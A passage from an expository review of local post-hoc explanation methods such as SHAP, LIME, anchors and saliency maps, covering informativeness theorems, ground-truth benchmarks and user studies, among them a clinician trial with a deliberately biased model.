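With $L = 1$, $\delta = 0.05$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, this comes to 92 per cent after five queries. The number of queries needed grows exponentially with the number of columns that may have to change together. Bilodeau and colleagues estimate roughly 20,000 queries for ten pixels that might hold a watermark.

This approach works well for a property of the whole input, as long as someone has thought of that property. For example, fading the tint of a sepia photograph in ten steps takes ten queries, no matter how many patches the picture has.

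### Explanations that rule nothing out

In a paper since retitled *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, Günther and colleagues ask whether a reader learns anything substantial about the model from an explanation that she hadn't already learned from the prediction. They don't fix in advance which question the explanation should answer.

Their definition starts from a class of models that the reader considers possible, such as all decision trees, which split the data on one column at a time and give a fixed output at each end point, or leaf. After seeing the prediction for $x_0$, she can discard every tree that predicts something else there. After seeing the explanation, she can also discard every tree for which the explanation would have been different. The explanation is informative if the set left after this second step is less complex than the set before it, not just smaller.

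Complexity here means the ability to fit noise. Draw $n$ random inputs, toss a coin to label each one +1 or −1, and look for the function in the set that agrees best with the labels. The average agreement over many repetitions is the set's Rademacher complexity:

$$R_n(\mathcal{F}) = \mathbb{E}\left[\,\sup_{g \in \mathcal{F}} \frac{\sigma_1\, g(x_1) + \dots + \sigma_n\, g(x_n)}{n}\right],$$

where $\sigma_i$ is the coin toss for input $x_i$. If the trees that remain can fit random labels as well as before, the model could still do almost anything on other inputs, and the explanation has not narrowed down its behaviour.

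By this definition, SHAP is uninformative for decision trees of unlimited depth. Its scores at $x_0$ depend on the average output and on the model's outputs for inputs that share at least one exact value with $x_0$. If the columns are continuous, $n$ random inputs will almost surely share no values with $x_0$. A deep enough tree can have a separate tiny leaf for each of these inputs, labeled by its coin flip, while its outputs on the rest of the space produce the required scores.

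The same holds for sums of one-column functions when each function is a tree of unlimited depth. This is more surprising, because SHAP recovers each column's contribution exactly in such a model. The result still holds because the contribution at one income doesn't restrict the contribution at any other.

Anchors have the same limitation for deep trees if their precision is below 1. With a precision of 0.95, the prediction can differ in 5 per cent of the rule's region, which is enough to contain $n$ tiny leaves.

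The positive results need a restriction on the model or a stronger explanation. Suppose the reader knows that the tree has at most $K$ levels, and therefore at most $2^K$ leaves. Some sets of random labels use all of these leaves, so none remains for adjusting the average output or the rule's precision. SHAP and imperfect anchors then become informative for large enough $n$. Alternatively, the explanation can cover a region of inputs. An anchor with a precision of exactly 1 is informative even for trees of any depth, because every input that satisfies the rule must have the same label. A counterfactual explanation, which gives a changed input that would get a different label, is also informative if it comes with a guarantee that no closer input would get a different label.

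The positive results are weak because "shallow" covers any tree with a known depth limit, even one with 30 levels and a billion leaves, and "informative" covers any reduction in complexity, however slight. Günther and colleagues acknowledge that their framework doesn't yet measure how much an explanation reveals.

The negative result for anchors is also weaker than it looks. With a rule whose precision is 0.95, someone can correctly predict the label of a random input that satisfies it 95 per cent of the time, whatever the tree. The rule can still count as uninformative, because the definition allows the tree to be chosen after the test inputs are drawn, with every exception placed on one of them. Likewise, "you would have got the loan at 50,000" counts as uninformative for deep trees if it carries no guarantee about other incomes, although it may be all the applicant wanted to know. Günther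 and colleagues consider informativeness necessary for a useful explanation. These two cases suggest that it's necessary for learning how the model behaves in general, but not for predicting typical outputs or answering one question.

### Complex is not the same as non-local

None of these theorems is about causes that are spread over the input. They concern functions that can change freely from one place to the next, and that is a separate matter:

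| | Simple response | Complex response |
|---|---|---|
| Cause in one unit | Output rises in proportion to income | Output zigzags as income rises |
| Cause in the whole input | Output is the mean of all pixels | Output zigzags as the mean rises |

A model that averages all the pixels in a picture depends on the whole input, and SHAP recovers it exactly. A reader who knows that the model is linear can divide each pixel's score by its distance from the baseline to get the pixel's weight, then predict the output for any picture. In the income table, the prediction depends on only one column, but the score still doesn't show which way to change the income.

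Knowing that the model is linear helps a reader interpret the pixel scores, but the scores don't contain that information. Sixteen equal scores also fit a model that needs all sixteen patches, or one that takes a majority vote.

The two properties sometimes overlap, because a model's simplicity depends on how one writes it down. A count or an average has a short formula but needs a large decision tree. Parity over ten yes-or-no columns takes one line to state but needs a tree with 1,024 leaves. A depth limit that makes SHAP informative may therefore exclude the models that respond to the whole input.

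Real models are not arbitrary functions, and the theorems lose force wherever a reader knows in what way hers is restricted. Some restrictions help a lot and others hardly at all:

- A *limit on steepness* doesn't restore the guarantee, as Bilodeau and colleagues point out. If the income model can change by at most five points per 10,000, a model that rises by the full five on either side of the applicant's income can have any score from −2 to +2. So can one that falls by five.
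- A *known direction*, such as a promise that the output never falls as income rises, answers the question about direction without any explanation. But it doesn't reveal whether income matters nearby. The outputs 40, 45, 50, 55, 60 and 40, 50, 50, 50, 60 both give the applicant a score of 0.
- *Reference data close to the input* remove one of Bilodeau and colleagues' assumptions, at the price of a narrower comparison.
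- *Columns with few distinct values* undermine Günther and colleagues' proof for SHAP. It relies on random inputs sharing no value with $x_0$, whereas in a real table half of the rows may share the applicant's sex. The conclusion could still hold for such data, but it would need another argument.

Bilodeau and colleagues' experiments are a reason not to assume that some restriction of this kind is present. Even for small networks trained on real data, SHAP did little better than chance at predicting the effect of small changes.

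### A legal right to an explanation

Günther and colleagues find it hard to imagine that local post-hoc explanations in their current form could be appropriate under Article 86 of the EU's AI Act, or for auditing and high-risk uses in general. The developer would have to supplement these explanations, for instance with an assurance that the model is simple or that the explanation is stable in a stated region around the input.

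It is less certain that the law requires as much as their definition does, and they note that the law's interpretation is still disputed. If an explanation only has to give the grounds for one decision, it doesn't have to narrow down how the model behaves on other inputs. But if the applicant should be able to use the explanation to contest the decision or improve her next application, the results on small changes apply directly, and a SHAP score is a poor basis for either.

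The problem is worse because the provider can choose the settings. In the model that rises near her income, the applicant's score is +10 when the bank compares her with all five income groups, 0 when it compares her only with people who earn between 30,000 and 50,000, and −5 when it compares her with those who earn 50,000. All three are correct SHAP scores. In *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) argue against relying on such methods to meet legal duties when the explainer and the recipient have opposing interests, as a bank and a rejected applicant do.

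Outsiders can check explanations, but the work is laborious. In *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024) study how an auditor or a group of users can look for contradictions by pooling many decisions and their explanations. They prove upper and lower bounds on the number of queries needed. A certified region is no easier to check from outside. If an auditor draws 1,000 copies that satisfy an anchor and all of them get the same label, she can be 95 per cent confident that the precision is above 99.7 per cent. More copies bring that figure closer to 100, but no number of them can establish a precision of exactly 1, which Günther and colleagues' theorem requires for unlimited trees. Only someone with access to the model's internals could certify that.

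## Tests where the right answer is known

Siegel, Cole and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI Methods for Neuroimaging*, trained a network to estimate age from brain scans, then compared explanations of its output for patients with multiple sclerosis and for healthy people. Two methods gave the ventricles, the fluid-filled spaces inside the brain, more weight in the patients, while two others gave them less. Readers can't tell from the explanation maps which result is right, because nobody knows what the network computes.

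Measuring fidelity doesn't show whether an explanation is correct either, because a mask that damages the image distorts both the explanation and its test. Some researchers therefore create data for which the correct explanation is known. They draw a shape into an image, assign the label based on the shape, train a model until it gets the labels right, and check whether the explanation marks the shape.

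### Two definitions of "right"

*A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti, 2026) distinguishes two definitions of the right answer, which can be either the features linked to the label in the data or the features the model uses. The definition determines whether a correct explanation is reliable about the label or about the model.

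The definitions give different answers when a model takes a shortcut. Siegel and colleagues give the example of a network that estimates the volume of the hippocampus from the size of the ventricles, because the two vary together. A map that marks the ventricles then correctly shows the region the model uses, but not the region that defines the label.

They also come apart when the model has done nothing wrong, because of suppressor variables. A suppressor is a feature that has no link to the label by itself but helps the model to remove noise from a feature that does. Clark, Karastoyanov and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of whitening on explanation performance*, use an example with two features, which we can picture as the brightness of two patches in a photograph:

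$$x_1 = y + \eta_1, \qquad x_2 = \eta_2 .$$

The label $y$ is 1 or −1, and only the first patch contains it. Both patches also contain noise from the lighting, with a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of 0.8. The best linear rule turns out to be the sign of

$$f = x_1 - 0.8\,x_2 ,$$

which uses the second patch to estimate the lighting and subtracts it from the first. The second patch alone predicts the label no better than a coin toss, and the first alone is right 84 per cent of the time. The rule that uses both is right 95 per cent of the time.

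Suppose that $x_1 = -0.2$ and $x_2 = -1.5$. The first patch is slightly dark, which by itself suggests $y = -1$, but the second shows that the whole scene is dark. The output is $-0.2 + 1.2 = 1$, so the rule correctly predicts $y = 1$. With a baseline of 0, occlusion, SHAP and LIME all give the first patch a score of −0.2 and the second a score of 1.2. These scores describe the model perfectly, but they are badly wrong by the first definition because the patch with the large score has no link to the label.

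Each definition suits a different reader. A high score on a patch that only records the lighting would mislead a doctor who uses the map to look for signs of disease, but leaving that patch out would mislead an engineer who wants to know what will happen when the lighting changes.

### Block shapes on three backgrounds

Clark, Wilming and Haufe (2023), in *XAI-TRIS*, built a benchmark on the first definition. Its images are 64 by 64 grey pixels and contain one or two tetrominoes, which are shapes made of four square blocks. One shape looks like a T and the other like an L. There are four tasks:

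| Task | What decides the label | Accuracy on white noise | On smoothed noise | On photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed place | A T near the top left or an L near the bottom right | 90.1% | 99.9% | 93.9% |
| Multiplicative | The same, but the shape scales the background instead of being added to it | 100% | 98.5% | 91.3% |
| Moved and rotated | A T or an L, anywhere and in any of four orientations | 100% | 100% | 99.9% |
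| Exclusive-or | Both shapes are always there, each added or subtracted, and the label says whether their signs match | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The accuracies are for a convolutional network. Clark and colleagues also trained a four-layer fully connected network, which got at least 99.9 per cent on exclusive-or, and a linear model, which can only learn the first task. In white noise every pixel varies independently. Smoothing makes neighbouring pixels alike, so background pixels next to the shape indicate the noise under it and can act as suppressors. The photographs come from ImageNet.

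Only the exclusive-or task has a joint cause. A shape that moves from picture to picture is still a local cause in each picture. In the fixed-place task, the evidence is slightly distributed, because the absence of a T is as informative as the presence of an L. The right answer for that task includes both places.

Clark and colleagues took the absolute value of every score and graded the maps mainly by two measures. The first is based on the earth mover's distance, the least work needed to move the scores $s$ onto the true pixels $F$. They divide this by the largest distance between two pixels, $\delta_{\max}$, and subtract the result from 1. The second, importance mass accuracy, is the share of the total score that falls on true pixels:

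$$\mathrm{EMD} = 1 - \frac{\mathrm{OT}(s, F)}{\delta_{\max}}, \qquad \mathrm{IMA} = \frac{\sum_{i \in F} s_i}{\sum_i s_i} .$$

A perfect map scores 1 on both. In the exclusive-or task, the two shapes cover about an eighth of the image, so a map with equal scores everywhere has an IMA of about 0.125.

The study compared sixteen explanation methods with four controls that ignore the model: two edge filters, random scores and the image itself. No method was best in every test. With smoothed backgrounds, the Laplace filter, one of the two edge filters, located the shapes better than nearly all the methods on both the exclusive-or task and the moved shapes, even though the models being explained solved the tasks almost perfectly.

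The outline of the shape was easy for the edge filter to detect, though, because a smoothed background has hardly any sharp edges of its own. The comparison is a fair criticism of the explanations, but it doesn't show that edge filters explain anything.

On the moved shapes, however, explanations of the convolutional network scored very well on both measures compared with most other combinations of task and model. Clark and colleagues advise caution about this result, because they had to make the shapes highly visible before the models could learn the task. On white noise, they set the shape's strength to 0.575, compared with 0.1 for exclusive-or. The result is still evidence that explanations can work when the cause changes place from one input to the next.

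Most of the sixteen methods use gradients or other internals of the network, including Gradient SHAP, the SHAP variant in the main results, so the results for LIME and SHAP need separate treatment. For every kind of model, including the linear one on the simplest task, LIME often produced maps that made no sense. It did better on a version of the benchmark with images of 8 by 8 pixels. The most likely reason for the failures on the linear model is the number of units. With default settings, each of the 4,096 pixels is a unit, and the regression needs at least that many altered copies of the image to determine its weights. Non-locality can't be the reason, because the model is linear. Sampled Shapley values, which are computed by removing pixels, performed much like the gradient versions of SHAP in most cases.

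Even full marks on the exclusive-or task would be weak evidence that an explanation captures joint causes. Additive scores have no term for a match between two shapes, and the test doesn't require one, because it measures only whether the scores fall on the shapes. A map that highlighted both shapes would get full marks whether the model compared the shapes or merely added them up. Under IMA, a map that highlighted only one shape would also get full marks.

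The first definition also has a problem here. The T is added in half the images of each class and subtracted in the other half, so none of its pixels is linked to the label by itself. The same is true of the L, which makes the individual pixels of both shapes as uninformative as a suppressor. Clark and colleagues count the shapes as important because their definition also includes features that are associated with the label by construction. That is sensible, but it means that the benchmark rewards explanations for highlighting the shapes and penalises them for highlighting suppressors, even though both are informative only in combination with other features.

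### How much of the failure comes from the background

The accuracy figures suggest that the models used the smoothed backgrounds. On the fixed-place task, the linear model was right 89.7 per cent of the time on white noise and 100 per cent of the time on smoothed noise, even though the shapes on smoothed noise were fainter (a strength of 0.02 instead of 0.03). The obvious explanation is that it cancelled the noise by comparing the shape with its surroundings, as in the example with two patches. So some of the score assigned to the background probably reflected what the model used, and counts as an error only under the first definition.

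Clark and colleagues tested how much the correlation matters by whitening the 8 by 8 images with smoothed backgrounds. Whitening is a linear transformation that makes the pixels uncorrelated while each new pixel still corresponds to an old one. They applied five such transformations, trained new models on the results, and explained those models with sixteen methods. Averaged over all methods and tasks, three of the five transformations brought the scores nearly back to the level for white noise. The four tasks stayed the same, so on average most of the extra loss on smoothed backgrounds comes from correlation between pixels. Some methods improved much more than others, though, and the result doesn't explain why the scores on white noise were imperfect.

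The mathematics of the two-patch example gives a different ranking. Partial regression is the only transformation that reduces the suppressor's weight to zero there, but it was among the two least effective in the image experiments. It replaces each feature with what is left after predicting it from the others. For the first patch, that is $x_1 - 0.8\,x_2$, which is the whole rule. The new explanation gives all the credit to the first feature, but that feature now contains the second patch. The second patch is still subtracted, but this happens before the model, so the explanation can't show it.

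### Watermarks on cats and dogs

Features other than correlated noise can also get high scores. In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) used 4,800 photographs of cats and 4,800 of dogs, and added a translucent watermark to the upper part of some of them. In one training set, 80 per cent of the dogs and 20 per cent of the cats had the watermark, so it was a clue to the label. In another, half of each had it, so it gave no clue. A third set had no watermarks.

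As expected, the AUC of the network trained with the clue fell from 0.92 on similar images to 0.79 when the watermark no longer indicated the animal, while the AUC of the network trained on balanced watermarks stayed at about 0.89 throughout.

The explanations differed little according to whether the watermark had been a clue in training. Clark and colleagues divided the average score inside the watermarked area by the average over the whole image. The presence of a watermark in the test image accounted for more than 45 per cent of the variation in this ratio, while its role as a clue in training accounted for at most 3 per cent. The maps highlighted the watermark even for networks trained on images without one. The scores fell considerably when bright pixels were represented by small numbers instead of large ones, which suggests that the methods respond partly to the size of the input values.

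The watermark is in one fixed place, so non-locality did not cause this failure. The failure is also not direct evidence against LIME or occlusion, because all five methods in the study use gradients or pass scores back through the network. Occlusion would at least have measured how the output changes when the watermark is removed. SHAP may share part of the problem when its baseline is black, because a bright pixel is then further from the baseline and gets a larger score for the same weight.

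In a companion experiment, Clark and colleagues changed the lightness of the entire image, a whole-input property. They split each image into three channels, one of them lightness, and measured how much of the total score that channel received. The results again pointed to salience. They could measure lightness's share only because it had its own channel, much as the earlier example of sixteen patches needed "level" as a unit.

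### Logic gates with independent inputs

Schwenke and Atzmueller (2025), in *Saliency Maps are Ambiguous*, avoided suppressors by making all inputs independent. They built 21 small datasets in which logic gates determine the label. An AND gate outputs true when all its inputs are true, an OR gate when at least one is, and an exclusive-or gate when exactly one is. Each dataset also has dummy inputs that no gate uses. They trained small convolutional networks and transformers, and based their main results on the roughly three quarters that had perfect accuracy.

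An explanation fails on an example if an input that is needed for the label scores lower than the highest dummy. The table gives the failure rate for some of the fourteen methods, with both classes counting equally:

| Method | How it works | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | gradients | 26% |
| Guided GradCAM | gradients and internal activations | 28% |
| Feature permutation | shuffles one input at a time | 35% |
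| Kernel SHAP | masks | 45% |
| GradCAM | gradients and internal activations | 46% |
| SHAP-IQ | masks, with scores for pairs | 52% |

These are high rates for such small problems, and neither correlation nor salience can explain them. Exclusive-or was generally the hardest gate. On datasets with only AND and OR gates, Kernel SHAP came second among the fourteen methods, with an average rank of 3.9 over all the measures in the study. Its rank was 8.8 with only exclusive-or gates and 10.3 with all three kinds. Feature permutation, which also alters inputs, did best of all the methods on the datasets with only exclusive-or gates. Schwenke and Atzmueller think that classes in photographs and text mostly resemble AND and OR, which would help explain why SHAP is popular, but they argue this without having measured it.

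Kernel SHAP's failures on joint causes can't come only from its additive form, because exact Shapley values have the same form and would pass the test on a two-input exclusive-or. If the baseline values come from the data, the model's average confidence in the right label is ½, and learning one input leaves it there. Learning both raises it to 1, so each input gets ¼ and every dummy gets 0. With four inputs, of which one is true, the true input gets 0.06 and each of the three false ones gets 0.23. All four still score above the dummies, but a small sampling error could push the true input below one of them. Estimation, the choice of baseline and small effects of the dummies on the network's output must account for some of Kernel SHAP's failures. SHAP-IQ was at a further disadvantage because the test reduced its scores for pairs to one score per input.

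A common way to grade an explanation is to delete the low-scoring inputs and train a new model on the rest. The datasets also show that high accuracy in the new model is weak evidence that the explanation kept the right inputs. Schwenke and Atzmueller deleted every input that scored no higher than the highest-scoring dummy. Because they knew the gates, they could calculate the best accuracy possible from the remaining values alone. After deletions based on Kernel SHAP, the new networks exceeded that accuracy by 17 percentage points on average, because they had learned to predict the label from the pattern of deletions. After deletions based on feature permutation, they exceeded it by 3.5 points.

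### Brain scans with verified answers

Siegel and colleagues designed their main tests so that the two definitions agree. They used about 45,000 scans from the UK Biobank, a large British health study, and left the images unaltered. What they changed was the quantity to predict:

1. Take a measurement of one brain region, such as the volume of the caudate nucleus.
2. Summarise the measurements of other regions by a few components that capture what they have in common, such as head size or the effects of age.
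3. Subtract whatever those components predict, and train the network on the remainder.
4. Blank out the region, train again, and check that the network can no longer predict the remainder.

The last step worked. For example, a network given the whole scan explained 74 per cent of the variance in the brightness of the left pallidum, while one given the scan without that region explained none. In the chest X-ray experiments, by contrast, new networks could predict race almost as well when any one cell of the grid was removed. In the brain scans the information is in one place, so a map that marks other places is wrong about both the label and the model.

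In other tasks, the cause was spread across more than one part of the brain. For two "artificial diseases", a person counted as ill if one region had a high value and another had a low one. Another task was to predict the total load of white-matter lesions, which are small areas of damage that vary in number and location from person to person.

The gradient method SmoothGrad consistently located the right regions, both for single regions and for spread-out patterns, though its maps of lesions were less sharp for individual people. GradCAM often missed even single regions, and layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the output back through the network layer by layer, marked large areas unrelated to the task. On ordinary photographs, GradCAM and layer-wise relevance propagation did better than SmoothGrad. Siegel and colleagues conclude that these two methods suit the sharp edges of photographs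 but not the soft contrasts of brain scans.

The benchmark did not compare LIME, Kernel SHAP, anchors or occlusion, so it is no evidence for or against them. GradCAM did not cope with single regions and SmoothGrad did not fail on lesions, which suggests that spread-out causes were not the main obstacle. However, a lesion load is close to a sum over places, so a map of places suits it well. For the artificial diseases, a map earns full credit for marking both regions, even though it doesn't show that one value must be high and the other low.

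### When the model defines the answer

Miró-Nicolau and colleagues adopt the second definition. They start from FunnyBirds, a set of computer-drawn birds whose species depends on parts such as the beak, wings and tail. The true importance of part $j$ is the fall in the output when the program redraws the bird without it:

$$g_j = f(x) - f(x \setminus S_j).$$

The training images include birds with missing parts, so the model isn't seeing anything strange, and this removes most of the damage that masks usually do. From the birds they made black-and-white silhouettes, and also time series that record the distance from the centre of the bird to each point on its outline. A third dataset is a table with three columns. The figures below are the average overlap between explanation and truth, where 1 is a perfect match:

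| Method | Silhouettes | Time series | Table |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.29 | 0.44 | 0.56 |
| Kernel SHAP | 0.34 | 0.01 | 0.60 |
| RISE | 0.34 | 0.52 | not tested |
| Plain gradient | 0.38 | not tested | 0.98 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.38 | not tested | 0.64 |

On silhouettes, LIME had the lowest overlap of the six methods tested but was the most likely to rank an important point above a random one. The probability was 0.93 for LIME and 0.85 for Kernel SHAP, while gradient-based methods were close to 0.5, the level of pure guessing. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues attribute this to the superpixels, which separate the bird from the background before the model is involved, so LIME found the bird without identifying the parts that mattered.

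Kernel SHAP's very poor results on time series have more to do with how the input was divided than with the model. Kernel SHAP treated each of up to 1,251 time steps as a separate unit, whereas RISE masked longer stretches. For the silhouettes, Kernel SHAP used only 25 altered copies per explanation, while LIME used 1,500.

The result for the table depends almost entirely on the definition. A column there has 101 levels from 0 to 1, and its true importance is the change in output when it drops by one level. That is nearly the gradient, so the gradient's 0.98 is no surprise. LIME and SHAP compared the input with a baseline of 0, which is a different question. The labels depend on whether this sum exceeds 0.6:

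$$0.5\sin\!\big(\tfrac{\pi}{2}x_1\big) + 0.25\sin\!\big(\tfrac{\pi}{2}x_2\big) + 0.125\sin\!\big(\tfrac{\pi}{2}x_3\big).$$

For the input (1, 0.5, 0.5), the sum is 0.765, and the first column contributes 0.5 of it. Setting that column to 0 changes the label. But the sine curve is flat at its top, so lowering the column by one level hardly changes the sum, and the one-level rule gives the column about 1.5 per cent of the total importance. SHAP would give it 65 per cent. Both figures are correct for the formula, but the benchmark counts SHAP's as wrong.

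The bird test defines a part's true importance by occlusion, with well-chosen units and a clean baseline, so it misses redundant evidence, as occlusion did with the two school buses. If either the beak or the tail is enough to identify a species, each has a true importance of zero under this definition, and SHAP would score lower for dividing the credit between them. The ground truth doesn't include sufficient sets, so an explanation that correctly named the beak and the tail as two such sets would have nothing to be compared with.

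## What happens to people who rely on them

Benchmarks grade a map against a known answer, but the people who use explanations never see that grade. They look at a map or a list of scores, form an idea of what the model is doing, and then act on its prediction or overrule it. This can harm them in three ways:

- *A false belief about the model.* A reader sees one bright patch marked in red and concludes that it decided the label, when the model averages the whole image.
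- *Accepting a wrong prediction.* A doctor finds a heatmap over the lungs convincing and diagnoses pneumonia in a patient who doesn't have it.
- *Rejecting a right prediction.* A doctor sees a map that looks like noise and overrules a model that was correct.

People can misunderstand a model without making a wrong decision, since the prediction they accept may be correct. They can also accept a wrong prediction from a model they understand, if they can't spot the mistake. Researchers test people's beliefs about the model with forward simulation, in which people predict its output. To study decisions, researchers show people the prediction, with or without an explanation, and count how often the people's final answers are right.

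### Accurate heatmaps that many readers couldn't use

In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran a forward simulation test in which they controlled exactly how correct the explanations were. They recruited 200 people online, all with at least a bachelor's degree, and showed them curves of 200 time steps. Each curve was a random wiggle with one 30-step feature added at a random place. The AI assigned the curve to class A if the feature was a peak and to class B if it was a valley. The wiggle had its own peaks and valleys of about the same size, so people needed the explanation, a heatmap, to find the added one. The heatmap marked the place but didn't show whether to look for a peak, a trend or something else.

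Baer and colleagues simulated both the AI and the explanation method. They made the heatmaps less correct by sliding the highlighted stretch sideways until it overlapped the true one by 85, 70 or 55 per cent. Each participant predicted the AI's answer for 20 curves with feedback and then for 20 more without it. Afterwards, the researchers asked participants what pattern the AI was using.

| Overlap | Shift in time steps | Correct predictions | People who named the rule |
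|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 4.5 | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 9 | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 13.5 | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

Guessing gives 50 per cent accuracy. Accuracy was clearly lower at 70 and 55 per cent overlap than at 100. Reducing overlap from 70 to 55 per cent made no meaningful difference, and the data rule out a further drop in accuracy of ten points or more. The result for 85 per cent overlap is inconclusive, because the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from a loss of 14.8 points to a gain of 1.7. This uncertainty matters because Baer and colleagues think real explanation methods could plausibly differ from one another by about this much.

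Individual scores were split with perfect heatmaps: 23 of the 51 people got at least 16 of the 20 test curves right, while many others stayed near chance. At 70 and 55 per cent overlap, nobody got more than 15. The standard deviation of scores in these two groups was about 13 percentage points, compared with about 11 if everyone had tossed a coin for each curve. Moving the highlight by nine steps out of 200 was enough to leave most people scoring close to chance.

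People who predicted well couldn't always name the rule. Of the 23 who predicted well with perfect heatmaps, 12 named the rule, nine named a wrong one and two reported no pattern. Some of the nine may have recognised the right shape without being able to describe it. At 85 per cent overlap, nine of the 17 people who named the rule still scored below 80 per cent. Across all four groups, 23 people described only the highlighted areas, not the curve.

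People were poor judges of whether they understood the AI. With perfect heatmaps, 59 per cent agreed that they understood how it worked. With 70 per cent overlap, 40 per cent still agreed, and with 55 per cent overlap, 37 per cent did, although fewer than one in ten in either case could name the rule.

Every group saw some heatmap, so the experiment can't show whether a displaced heatmap is worse than none. The conditions also favoured heatmaps, because the cause was always one contiguous stretch, the rule was simple, and in the best group the highlight was in exactly the right place. More than half of that group still failed to reach 80 per cent. A non-local cause would probably make the reader's job harder, but the experiment doesn't measure by how much. Its measure of correctness also wouldn't work for such a cause, because if the class depended on the mean of all 200 steps, any highlighted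 stretch would lie entirely within the cause and count as fully correct.

### What heatmaps make people notice

Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues (2020) used a real network and ordinary photographs in *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*. They asked 64 people with technical backgrounds to predict whether the network would detect a cat or a horse in each of 14 photographs. For each prediction, participants saw 12 similar photographs with the network's results. Half the participants also saw heatmaps for these examples, made with layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). The researchers had tried LIME in pilot studies, but most pilot participants preferred LRP's outlines to LIME's patches.

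People who saw heatmaps predicted the network's output correctly 60.7 per cent of the time, compared with 55.1 per cent for those who didn't. The difference was only just statistically significant (p = 0.045) and amounts to less than one photograph in 14. The network reported the animal in ten of the 14 photographs, so answering "yes" every time would have scored 71 per cent, though participants couldn't know that. They expected the network to be right in 67 per cent of cases, but it was right in only 43 per cent, and they did worse than chance on the photographs it got wrong. Heatmaps made no difference to their confidence.

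The same participants listed the features they thought the network was sensitive to. Alqaraawi and colleagues sorted the answers into features that a heatmap can mark, such as ears, legs or a saddle, and general attributes, such as colour, background, contrast and lighting. General attributes made up 16 per cent of the answers from participants who saw heatmaps, compared with 45 per cent from those who did not.

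This is good evidence that heatmaps steer people's attention towards features with a specific location in the image, but weaker evidence that people overlooked a real cause. The figures are shares, so the share for general attributes would fall even if people with heatmaps mentioned just as many of them but listed more ears and legs. Alqaraawi and colleagues also didn't test whether this network responded to lighting or contrast. If it didn't, the people who mentioned these less often were closer to the truth.

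They propose showing descriptors of the whole image, such as overall brightness and contrast, next to the heatmap. This resembles adding "level" as a unit for the sixteen-patch image, and it would at least allow the display to include a whole-image cause. They didn't test it on people. They also warn that people may already be inclined to blame brightness for a network's mistakes when it isn't the main reason, and that displaying a brightness figure could encourage this. To avoid this, the display would have to show how much the output changes with brightness as well as how bright the image is.

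Highlighting parts of an input can also correct users who wrongly believe a prediction depends on the whole input. Alqaraawi and colleagues describe a study by Springer and Whittaker of a system that estimated the mood of people's written experiences. Users had assumed that the system took the overall context into account. They learned from the highlighted words that it only gave each word a weight, and they were disappointed.

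### Clinicians with a biased model

In December 2023 Sarah Jabbour and colleagues at the University of Michigan published a randomised trial in the medical journal *JAMA*. The participants were 457 doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants who treat hospital patients. Each reviewed nine descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including symptoms, laboratory results and a chest X-ray, and judged whether the patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD).

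Two of the nine cases came without AI and served as a baseline, and one came with advice from a hypothetical colleague. The other six came with a model's estimates, and in three of those the researchers had biased the model on purpose. They assigned 226 clinicians at random to see heatmaps along with the estimates, while the other 231 saw the estimates alone. Baseline accuracy was 73 per cent. The Hospitalist, a publication for hospital doctors, gives these changes from the baseline, in percentage points:

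| Model | Without heatmaps | With heatmaps |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The biased predictions caused the harm, since accuracy fell by 11.3 points even among clinicians who saw no heatmap. The effect of the explanation is the difference between the two columns. With the biased model, it was about two points in the explanation's favour, which Healthcare Dive reports was not statistically significant. The heatmaps therefore didn't make accuracy worse, but they failed to protect clinicians from the biased predictions. The loss came mainly from lower specificity, as clinicians accepted wrong predictions and diagnosed conditions the patients didn't have.

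Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the heatmaps were meant to be obvious, with the model "completely focused" on areas unrelated to the disease. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* shows one that marks a patient's collarbones, ribs and spine, although pneumonia is a disease of the lungs. The model wrongly judged that the patient had pneumonia, and some clinicians still made the same diagnosis.

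The trial's registration, reproduced on the website Syfrah, helps show how local the planted causes were. It lists three biases, one for each diagnosis. The model always gave a high likelihood of heart failure if the patient's body-mass index was 30 or more, of pneumonia if the patient was 80 or older, and of COPD if the X-ray had gone through a "pre-processing filter".

These biases are artificial, but networks can learn such shortcuts by themselves. In *Deep Learning Applied to Chest X-Rays*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2020) trained networks to predict patients' attributes from X-rays alone. The AUC was 0.91 for a body-mass index of 30 or more, and between 0.72 and 0.95 for age, depending on the dataset. They also trained a network to diagnose heart failure on data in which the diagnosis coincided perfectly with the patient's sex. Its AUC was 0.66 on test patients for whom diagnosis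 and sex were unrelated, compared with 0.81 for a network trained on balanced data.

The evidence for age isn't confined to one small part of the X-ray and, like the evidence for race in the chest X-ray study, may be spread over much of it. In the 2020 paper, heatmaps for age marked bones and joints, and Jabbour and colleagues suspected that the network was using bone density. A heatmap can still help, because a clinician can see that the marks are on bones and ask what bones have to do with pneumonia. But she then has to guess that bone density matters, that it indicates age, and that the model is treating age as a sign of disease.

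A filter applied to an X-ray changes the whole picture, so a heatmap can't show a clinician that someone has filtered it, whichever regions it marks. The trial's registration doesn't specify the type of filter, but it may have been a Gaussian filter, as in the 2020 paper, which blurs the image by averaging each pixel with its neighbours. The heatmaps came from Grad-CAM, but LIME's patches would have had the same limitation.

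The main figures combine the three biases, so they can't show whether the clinicians failed because the causes were non-local. The registration lists accuracy for each diagnosis as a secondary outcome, and a separate figure for COPD would help, although COPD may also be harder or easier to diagnose than the other conditions. The researchers also didn't ask clinicians what they thought the model was doing, so the clinicians may have misread the heatmaps or ignored them. According to Healthcare Dive, two thirds of the clinicians didn't know that AI models could be systematically biased, which would have given them little reason to look for bias.

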